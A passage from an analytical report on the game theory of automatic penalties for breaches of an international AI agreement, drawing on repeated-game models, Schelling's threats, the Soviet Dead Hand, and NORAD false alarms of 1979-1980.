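Some triggers are so inaccurate that no penalty large enough to deter cheating makes the agreement better than having none. At the smallest deterrent penalty, the agreement is better only if d/e is greater than 2 − d. When detection rates are low, the trigger must therefore be about twice as likely to fire on a cheat as on a complying pair. With a detection rate (d) of 1.5% and a false-alarm rate (e) of 1%, the penalty L would have to be 391 to deter cheating, and complying would be worth about −0.94.

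Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, derived nearly the same expression for partners who deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, the loss from errors in each round is the gain from cheating divided by (d/e − 1). The factor (1 − d) is missing because a partner who cheats keeps that round's gain even if the alarm sounds.

Their paper also finds that faster reporting helps cooperation in the same way that greater patience does if monitoring is perfect, but makes cooperation harder if monitoring is imperfect and the partners are patient. An imperfect monitor that reports every day has 365 chances a year to raise a false alarm, and each decision rests on a single day's evidence. Waiting longer between reports lets evidence build up. For AI agreements, this case for slower reporting conflicts with Forethought's worry that a cheat may have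 finished before a slow monitor notices.

The one advantage of a severe penalty is that it lets designers set a higher threshold for triggering it. For example, a monitor that measures a data center's power use might catch 50% of breaches with a low threshold and raise false alarms 5% of the time. With a high threshold, it might catch only 10% of breaches, but false alarms would fall to 0.1%. The low threshold works with a penalty that leaves each state with a payoff of 0.78, and the loss from errors is 0.11 a round. The high threshold needs a much harsher penalty of −15, but the loss from errors is only 0.02 a round because compliant states almost never trigger the penalty.

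The severe design also depends much more on knowing the false-alarm rate, e, exactly. If both false-alarm rates turned out to be one percentage point higher, and the designers adjusted the penalties to maintain deterrence, the loss from errors would be 0.14 with the low threshold and 0.22 with the high one, so the milder, low-threshold design would be better. Rare errors are hard to measure, so the case for severe penalties is weakest when designers have had little chance to test the equipment.

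### Permanent and temporary punishment

States that sign an agreement expect it to last for years, so losing future cooperation is itself a penalty. The simplest version of this penalty is the "grim trigger", in which each side complies until the first sign of cheating and then never complies again.

*Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor and Solan, 2018) works through the calculation for a Prisoner's Dilemma almost identical to the one here, except that a lone cheat gets 4. Cheating gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if a player values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If the lone cheat gets 5 instead, the immediate gain is 2 and the threshold rises to a half.

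Patience is hard to observe, though. A government that expects to lose the next election may look much the same to its rival as one that plans for decades. Maor and Solan show that a patient player will still refuse to cooperate if it thinks the other player is probably impatient or probably has the same doubts about it.

False alarms reduce the value of an agreement enforced by a grim trigger. Suppose both states value each round at 95% of the one before, and an alarm now takes effect in the following round, after a cheating state has collected its payoff of 5. With perfect monitoring, endless compliance is worth 40 more to each state than having no agreement. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each round, that gain falls to 33.6. Cooperation then lasts 100 rounds on average before ending permanently, even though neither state has cheated.

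Temporary punishment does better. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) describes its best-known form, using firms that secretly agree to restrict output and keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output.

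For the two states, this means suspending the agreement for a while after an alarm. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, a suspension of two rounds is enough to deter cheating, because a state that cheats gains 2 immediately but loses about 3.2 in expected future cooperation. The agreement is then worth 39.3 more than no agreement, close to the 40 it would bring with perfect monitoring.

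False alarms do far more damage under a mutual-destruction penalty. Suppose each state gets −100 in the round when the penalty is carried out and 1 in each later round, when there is no agreement. The same false-alarm rate then reduces the value of the agreement from 40 to 17.5. Destruction accounts for about 16 of the 22.5 lost, and the remaining 6.4 is the later cooperation that the states can never recover. An estimate of L for an irreversible penalty has to include both losses, because a state that counts only its ruined data centers will set its tolerance for false alarms too high.

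In Green and Porter's model no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. When the price collapses, they all know that demand was weak, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't, each would have a reason to overproduce next time and blame the low price on weak demand. During the price war, each firm expects the others to compete, so competing is its own best choice. The punishment therefore needs no machine to carry it out, unlike a mutual-destruction penalty. Farrell and Maskin's objection still applies, because all the firms would gain by agreeing to skip the price war.

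Green and Porter argued that repeated price wars, which economists had tended to read as failed attempts to form a cartel, could equally be a sign that a cartel is working. An AI agreement that governments suspended for a few months every decade might likewise be working, but the public would probably conclude from a suspension that somebody had cheated.

The firms in this model cannot single out an offender, because they all sell the same product at one price. They also need to see the same signal, or some would start the price war while others kept restricting output. The same need is a reason for two states to rely on a shared monitor rather than on each side's secret intelligence.

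Easier terms can also reduce the harm from errors. In an earlier paper, Porter found that firms under such a scheme do best by giving up some profit in normal times, which makes cheating less tempting, so price wars can be rarer or shorter. The same follows from the formula above, where the 2 is a state's gain from cheating. If a treaty allowed somewhat larger training runs, reducing that gain to 1, false alarms would do half as much harm.

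Strangers who meet only once cannot rely on any of this, and AI agents that trade with one another may often be in that position. In some theories, strangers cooperate because a player who is cheated starts cheating others, and everyone fears setting off that spread. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) shows that this kind of cooperation breaks down if even a few players behave erratically.

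They find that cooperation can survive if players look at samples of their partners' past behavior and tolerate some cheating. All players cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no cheating and cheat a partner whose sample shows two or more instances, but only some cheat a partner whose sample shows one. This strategy fails for payoffs like those in the two-state table, where cheating gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against another cheat. It can work with those payoffs if players see only how their partners treated cooperators, because punishing a cheat then doesn't appear on a player's record.

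### How the risk accumulates

Even a small yearly risk of triggering the penalty by accident adds up over a long agreement. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one false trigger over 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At the same rate, an agreement that ran from 2027 until 2040, Plan A's target date, would face a risk of about 12%. Keeping the 50-year risk to 1% would require a yearly risk of about one in 5,000.

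Adding parties has a similar effect. Suppose 20 countries sign a treaty, each has its own monitor with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, and a single alarm ruins them all. The chance of a false trigger is then about 18% per round. With a loss of 100, complying would be worth roughly −16. Each monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% before the treaty was better than having no treaty. New members normally strengthen a treaty because they leave fewer rivals outside it, but under this penalty each one also adds a monitor whose false alarm could ruin the rest.

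The monitors might not be independent. If they all ran the same software and always made the same mistakes at the same time, the total risk would stay at 1%. Real systems would probably fall between these two cases. Independence over time is also doubtful, since alarms may be more common during a crisis, when operators are tense and both sides are doing unusual things.

Twenty years without a false trigger would not prove much about the risk. If the true rate were 1% a year, there would still be an 82% chance of such a record. Engineers would need about 300 independent trials without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it was below 0.1%. They could run that many trials on the equipment, but they could hardly simulate 3,000 realistic years of rivalry between two great powers.

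### Threats that leave something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) asks why anyone should prefer a moderate threat to an enormous one. Unlike a promise, which the person who made it must fulfill when it works, a threat has to be carried out only when it fails. Someone who threatens to blow up both parties when a milder threat would have been enough therefore seems to lose nothing by making the larger threat.

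A threat can fail because the other side does not hear it, cannot comply, or has unusual preferences. It may also be carried out by accident, as when a watchdog bites someone who did not trespass.

Schelling's model has one party who gains 1 by defying a threat and 0 by complying, and loses X if punished. The party making the threat gets 1 if the other complies, 0 if it accepts defiance, and loses Y if it punishes. Let π be the chance that the punishment follows defiance. The threat works only if π is at least

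1 / (1 + X)

Now suppose that the chance of an accident is απ, so that a threat more likely to punish defiance is also more likely to go off by mistake. The threat is worth making only if π is less than

1 / (α(1 + Y))

If X and Y are both 100 and α is 0.1, π must be between about 1% and 10%. A threat of certain punishment would carry a 10% chance of accident and be worth −9.1 to the party making it, while a threat with a 1% chance of punishment would be worth 0.9. The best threat is therefore the smallest that works, and if α is too high, no threat is worth making. In the notation used for the two states, α is e/d, so the ratio of detection to false alarms is also decisive in Schelling's model.

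His remedy is to make the punishment random. If the two states can destroy their data centers but have no smaller penalty available, the machine could destroy them after only 2.2% of alarms, chosen at random. With a loss of 100, a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, this would still deter cheating. The value of complying would rise from 1.97 to 2.98, and the risk of accidental destruction over 50 years would fall from 39% to about 1%. An actual smaller penalty would be better still, because under the random scheme a state that cheats and escapes destruction keeps everything it gained.

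In a crisis, the lottery can arise without anyone designing it. When a party makes what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance," even that party cannot be sure what will happen. If one of two people in a rowing boat says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over," the other won't believe it, but will have a reason to row if the first starts rocking the boat. Schelling saw limited wars between nuclear powers the same way. Neither side would choose a general war, but each knows that the fighting might escalate into one, so troops too few to win a battle may still deter an attack.

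This kind of threat avoids the credibility problem because nobody has to choose ruin at the end, but it works only if the danger is real. Schelling considers exposing both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the opponent refuses to comply. The accumulated risk is about 4% after a month and about 41% after a year, so the tactic makes sense only if the opponent can comply quickly.

A standing mutual-destruction penalty is worse in this respect because false alarms continue for as long as the machine is on, however well everyone behaves, whereas the person in the boat can stop rocking it once the other starts to row. A danger deters only to the extent that it rises when somebody misbehaves. In the first condition, e(3 + L) is subtracted because the risk to compliant states makes complying less attractive.

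Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We Haven't Got But One More Day*, describe brinkmanship as running a risk of catastrophe that is large enough to make the other side back off but small enough to tolerate. The two conditions at the start of this section are a version of that test for an automatic penalty. Keeping the risk in that range is hard. Dixit and colleagues argue that the United States and the Soviet Union both lost control of it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the textbook example of successful brinkmanship. If they are right, the crisis's peaceful ending is poor evidence that leaders can choose a level of danger and hold it there.

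More risk can even weaken deterrence. In Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a defender chooses how heavily to arm, a challenger decides whether to seize something, and the defender then gives way or fights. The longer a conventional war lasts, the more chances there are for a nuclear accident. This risk makes war worse for both sides, so it helps deter the challenger but may also leave the defender unwilling to fight. The defender then needs more conventional forces to make its threat to fight believable, which may help explain why NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent so much on them despite having nuclear weapons.

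In the model, evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of nuclear war is 5% when each side has an even chance of winning. If one side instead has a 90% chance, the war ends sooner and the risk falls to just under 2%. A state that fears accidents therefore has a reason to strike hard and finish quickly. Schram suggests that this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 with such force. Similarly, under an AI agreement with an accident-prone penalty, a state that had decided to cheat might choose the largest and fastest training run it could manage, rather than a small one that prolonged the danger.

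An automatic penalty does not require the defender to be willing to carry it out after a breach, but the defender must still be willing to switch the system on beforehand and to leave it on each year after that.

### Harsher penalties and reluctant judges

The analysis so far has assumed that designers can raise the penalty L without changing the detection rate d. A well-known argument in the economics of law enforcement makes the same assumption. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine is cheap, so a government can save money by catching very few offenders and fining them heavily. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991) gives the extreme version, in which the best fine under certain circumstances is everything the offender owns. The case for a mutual-destruction penalty combined with poor monitoring has the same form.

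Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, objects that a court which convicts only when guilt is beyond reasonable doubt will convict less often as the penalty rises, because judges and juries who know that a mistake would be terrible want more proof. Maximum penalties for every offense may therefore encourage crime. Andreoni concludes that the penalty should fit the crime.

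The more harm a mistaken penalty would do, the surer a panel would need to be before imposing it. Suppose the panel must confirm each alarm before the penalty takes effect, and its members rate the harm of letting a guilty state go at 10. If they also rate the harm of punishing an innocent pair of states at 10, they will act once they think guilt is more likely than not. If they rate it at 100, they need to be 91% sure, and at 1,000 they need to be 99% sure. The panel may never get evidence that strong about a secret training run.

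In the first condition, the term d(5 + L) measures how strongly the penalty deters cheating. With a loss of 10 and a detection rate of 50%, it is 7.5. If raising the loss to 100 made the panel so cautious that it confirmed only 5% of breaches, the term would fall to 5.25, and the more severe penalty would deter cheating less.

The panel's caution also prevents false triggers. Demanding more proof lowers both e and d, and if e falls by a larger proportion, the ratio between them improves, as it did with the high threshold on the power monitor. In *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, Rasmusen (1995) adds up the harm from crime, the harm from false convictions and the resources a court uses to avoid them. As the harm from an offense grows, the best policy sometimes jumps from one level of penalty and care to a much higher one. Similarly, for an AI treaty, a mild penalty with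 routine checks and a severe penalty with exhaustive checks might both be sensible, while a severe penalty with routine checks would be worse than either.

When a penalty is automated, the reluctance Andreoni describes probably moves from the moment of judgment to the drafting of the treaty. A harsh penalty does not make a machine hesitate, but people must choose the reading at which it fires. Negotiators who know that a false trigger would destroy their own country's data centers have the same reason as a jury to demand strong evidence, so they will probably ask for a high threshold. Some may also want one to leave themselves room to cheat.

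Automating the penalty lets both states see the threshold in advance and prevents a cheat from arguing its way out of punishment. But a judge can consider that suspicious power readings came from a faulty cooling system, or that a reading just below the usual threshold came with a confession, whereas negotiators have to fix the threshold before they know any of this. They may also leave the task to engineers whose careers would suffer more from a missed breach than from a false-alarm rate slightly above the specification, which would give the engineers a reason to set the threshold too low.

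## The Soviet Dead Hand and other plans for automatic retaliation

More than sixty years ago, nuclear strategists considered letting a machine carry out a ruinous threat, and the Soviet Union later went some way towards building such a machine.

### Kahn's machines

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the purest version of automatic retaliation in a 1960 book on nuclear war. In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn imagines spending $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life. Engineers bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer that monitors hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would kill the whole Soviet population, and retaliation would not depend on anyone in Washington being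 willing to order it.

According to the Hudson Institute, a think tank that Kahn helped to found, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought that, barring coding errors, the machine would seem ideal for deterring a direct attack. However, it is not controllable enough. If deterrence fails, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Having people control the switch instead of a computer would not satisfy Kahn either, because no country would want to pay billions to give a few individuals that much power. He believed most leaders would sooner risk a surprise attack, or give way to the point of surrender, than buy the machine.

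Kahn also considered using the device against lesser offenses. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world at any violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and each code would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build such a machine. This is the commitment race that Kokotajlo described for AI systems in 2019.

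Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine would make each side automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed, without killing everyone else. Of Kahn's inventions, it most closely resembles a mutual-destruction penalty between two states. Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's faults in a milder form. He thought its main advantage was psychological, since practical people would rather die by the enemy's weapons than by their own. Plan A's chip codes are similar in that each country would shut down the other's data centers rather than its own.

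### How Perimeter works

From the 1970s, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that American policy increased this fear. Carter's Presidential Directive 59 made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The United States then sent Pershing II missiles to West Germany, which the Kremlin thought might reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

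The Soviet answer was Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Hoffman, from the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system in 1984. By their accounts, it works roughly as follows:

1. **Activation.** The system is normally off. In a crisis, the leadership switches it on. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff, the top military command, that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles.
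2. **Detection.** Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the seismic shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions.
3. **Link check.** If the sensors register an attack, the system tests its connections to the General Staff. While a link still works, someone in authority is presumably alive to give orders. Yarynich said that if some time then passed without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would shut down.
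4. **Transfer of authority.** If the links are dead, the power to launch passes to three or four duty officers in a spherical concrete bunker deep underground.
5. **Command rockets.** If the officers decide to retaliate, they launch rockets that carry radio transmitters. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a survey of the Russian arsenal, these rockets would broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.

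Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, and Blair reported the same of truck-mounted missiles. Perimeter therefore keeps people in the launch process but removes most of those who could normally refuse to fire. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI and war, notes that the officer left with the decision would rank far below a senior commander.

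### How automatic it was

The best physical evidence comes from an exercise on November 13, 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair later pieced together the events from interviews with Russians who had designed and run the system, and American officials corroborated key details. The General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at a test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order by radio to missiles in Kazakhstan, and one of them launched towards Kamchatka. The exercise showed that the command rockets could launch a missile, but not how the sensors would perform in a nuclear war.

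Other claims about Dead Hand rest largely on testimony. In 1993 Blair wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated." The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but by no means impossible. By 2007 Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic."

Soviet insiders disagreed about whether an automatic trigger was ever put in place. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, which Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) compiled for the US Defense Department, collects interviews with Cold War planners. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the command rockets, without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in an interview with Hines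 that his own team had designed this trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it and it "was never realized." Akhromeev had supposedly acted on Korobushin's advice.

Two other officials also disagreed about whether the system had automatic triggers. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, said that a version with them was "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous.

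Hoffman sides with those who say that people stayed in charge. Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic design, Hoffman says, but backed off because even they thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of Hoffman's book, describes the system they built instead as semi-automatic. The rejected design was fail-deadly. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a leader who saw the first signs of an attack could have started a countdown, and the rockets would have launched unless an order to stop arrived in time. The planners worried that they might be unable to stop the countdown.

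The version with officers in the bunker seems more likely, but it has less independent support than the number of accounts suggests. Blair got key details from Yarynich, Hoffman also relied on Yarynich, and the survey of the Russian arsenal cites both Blair and Yarynich. Surikov and Danilevich are more useful witnesses because they separately describe the rejection of the automatic trigger.

### What its record shows about deterrence

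The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States, even though the system was supposed to deter it. Colonel Yarynich thought this was "utter stupidity," Hoffman recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) after Yarynich's death. Hoffman doesn't know why the Soviets kept the system secret but suspects they feared the Americans would target it if they learned of it.

Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, and Blair revealed it in 1993. American leaders didn't know about it during those eight years, so the peace of that period is no evidence that automatic threats work. They have known since 1993, but Russia's submarines and mobile missiles would give them good reason not to attack even without Perimeter.

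The lack of a known accident is also weak evidence that the system is safe. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, Korobushin replied that it was not switched on. If the leadership has activated it for a total of ten days since 1985, only those ten days count as evidence of its safety. Podvig (2025) finds almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents and relies mainly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

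The design makes a false trigger less likely because several things have to go wrong at once. Suppose that on any day of a crisis the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an explosion that never happened, and the links to Moscow have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the two faults are independent, they coincide about once in a million days. A single event that caused both would be far more dangerous. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables, but it would not set off the radiation sensors. A Soviet warhead that exploded by accident near the command center could set off every sensor and destroy the links too. Only the officers could then prevent a war, and they would have little information beyond the same misleading sensor readings.

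Leaving the choice to officers brings back the problem that retaliation gains them nothing, but that may not matter much when the loss is this large. In the earlier example with a loss of 100, a perceived chance of retaliation of just under 2% was enough to deter a state. An attacker would surely expect a higher chance than that from officers who believed an enemy had just destroyed Moscow. With a loss of 10, the necessary chance rises to about 13%, so a human veto weakens a moderate penalty more than an enormous one. For the most destructive penalties, full automation may add little deterrence while removing the last check on an error.

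### Whether it made waiting safer

A Soviet leader who received a warning of incoming missiles had a few minutes to choose between launching on what might be a false alarm and waiting, at the risk of dying before anyone gave the order to retaliate. Yarynich said that the leader could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that a real attack would still bring retaliation. On this view, the system's purpose was to reassure the Soviet leadership, so it could be useful even if the United States didn't know about it.

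Gennady Khromov, who worked on strategic weapons for the Soviet government's Military-Industrial Commission, supported part of this account. He said that Soviet leaders could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on their own territory, and that they used the warning time to prepare. If so, a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983 could not have led to a launch by itself.

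Others remembered a strategy of launching earlier. Korobushin told Hines that the main aim had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack, and that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, because they doubted that their missiles and communications would survive an American attack well enough to respond. Perimeter would have done little to reassure leaders who had these doubts.

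Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said in November 2018 that engineers had modernized Perimeter. In the same interview, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, he said that American missiles in Europe would leave Russia no choice but to plan for a preemptive strike. Even a country with a working Dead Hand apparently does not feel safe waiting if enemy missiles are close enough.

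Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, which is when the leadership would switch Perimeter on. The system may therefore reduce the risk of a hasty decision but add the risk of a mistaken one in the bunker. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

### American and British arrangements

The United States faced the same problem and relied more on people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American military commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's conditions are almost the same. This practice, called pre-delegation, needs no special machinery, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, in peacetime as well as in a crisis.

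The United States also had command rockets. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, retired in 1991, consisted of a few missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack had destroyed other communications, they would have broadcast a recorded launch order to missile crews. The crews would still have had to act on the order, whereas Perimeter's rockets could launch the missiles directly.

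Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four ballistic missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

The existence of these "letters of last resort" is public, but only the prime minister knows whether they order retaliation. An attacker therefore has to allow for a real chance of being destroyed, even if the prime minister has privately decided against retaliating, much as with Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. A hidden submarine also does not have to fire before the enemy's missiles land, so its commander can spend hours or days making sure that Britain has been destroyed. Perimeter's officers might have much less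 time, because the enemy can target the missiles they command.

### The 2019 proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need to automate its response to a nuclear attack because leaders have less and less time to decide. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles later cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might cut it to six. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning and destroy the command system first.

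Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, but they called this option antithetical to American values. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its rivals, hoping that shared danger would push everyone into arms control, but this would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part.

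Their fourth option was an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted and direct the forces to carry it out. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted eerie similarities to the Soviet system. Lowther and McGiffin stressed, however, that theirs would go much further than a dead man's switch, because it would assess the incoming threat and select the response itself. They also admitted that AI's failures were numerous and that it could not learn nuclear war by repeated practice, as a program learns Go. They wrote that their main concern was that the government should face the shortage of time, whichever remedy it chose.

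The proposal gives up Perimeter's best safeguard, which is to wait for nuclear explosions and the death of the leadership, both fairly hard to mistake. A system meant to respond before a missile lands six minutes after launch has to act on signs of incoming missiles, which are the readings most likely to be wrong. In the earlier formula, its false-alarm rate (e) would be much higher, and the loss (L) would be the largest possible.

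In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the threat was not new. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track but slower than an ordinary missile over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon can threaten ports but not a command center in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades, but American missile submarines at sea would survive to retaliate.

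O'Brien's second objection was that the data could be unreliable. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed false information to the sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and the networks that connect them. A Go program always has the exact position of the stones, but an AI commander's picture of events could be wrong. Designers could make it tolerate missing or strange data, but it might then ignore a real attack, which is the failure it was supposed to prevent. AI has improved enormously since 2019, so O'Brien's complaint that automated systems struggle even with clear data is now much weaker. Sabotaged sensors remain a problem, because even a more capable system cannot recover information that never reached it.

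O'Brien did want AI to help analysts. In 1962, American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that linked them at once could have warned leaders who were planning to invade Cuba. O'Brien preferred to address the threat of a surprise attack with mobile command posts, a president's plane that can refuel in the air, and letters of last resort, all of which give a person more time to decide.

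### Statements on keeping people in control

Russian politicians still use the Dead Hand as a threat. In the summer of 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to it in a public quarrel with Donald Trump, and on August 1 Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions in response. The exchange shows that reminding a rival of an automatic threat can provoke it as well as restrain it, though it isn't evidence of whether Perimeter was switched on.

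Several nuclear states have committed in writing to human control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It made a similar pledge with Britain and France in a joint paper that year. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in November 2024, according to the White House's written account. These are policy statements, which a later government could drop without breaking a treaty.

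Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would probably satisfy most of these promises, because a leader switches it on and officers decide whether to launch. The American wording is stricter because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision itself, which matters if the officers can see only what the machine reports. A rival would find any of these promises hard to check, because an automatic mode may be just a software setting, and Moscow hid an entire system of bunkers and rockets for eight years.

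## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

An automatic penalty depends on its sensors, and missile warning systems show how sensors have performed when governments had strong reasons to make them reliable. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes an American system in which satellites detected the heat of rocket engines and ground radars then tracked the missiles. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the main warning center in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent its results to three other command posts. If officers saw something suspicious, they could call conferences at three levels.

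| Conference | Who takes part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 |

The 147 conferences on possible threats come to nearly two a week. Only four alarms went further, each for a different reason. In October 1979 a radar mistook part of a rocket falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) recounts that William Odom, a White House military aide, got the call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Test data caused the alarm in November 1979. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles in an exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United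 States. A faulty chip caused the alarm in June 1980.

GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference on June 6, 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, puts the alarm below that level, so there were probably four such conferences.

Figures for other years are scarce. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports 43 to 255 display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, apparently excluding routine ones, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year. It adds that NORAD stopped releasing such numbers in the mid-1980s. In 1985, GAO told Congress that the false events were continuing.

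A machine set to fire whenever officers held a display conference about a possible threat would probably have fired within days. It would have fired four times in 18 months if it had been set to the second level of conference. No false alarms reached the third level, but only because people at the second level had stopped each one.

### Four false alarms

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with more than 200 submarine missiles already on their way. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, recalled that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told in one call that 250 missiles were coming and in a second that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

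The false alarm occurred while NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to Carter in one of the memos in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Officers at other command posts noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD gave the all-clear after eight minutes. Accounts also differ on how American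 forces responded. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nuclear forces had not raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but misleading him in a top secret memo that others could check would have been risky.

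The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled U.S. bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles heading for the country, and soon the Pentagon's command post was getting warnings too.

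NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip, worth 46 cents according to later GAO testimony, turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff couldn't see the error because they had no display of what their own system was sending. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack, and different posts received different numbers. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning reappeared.

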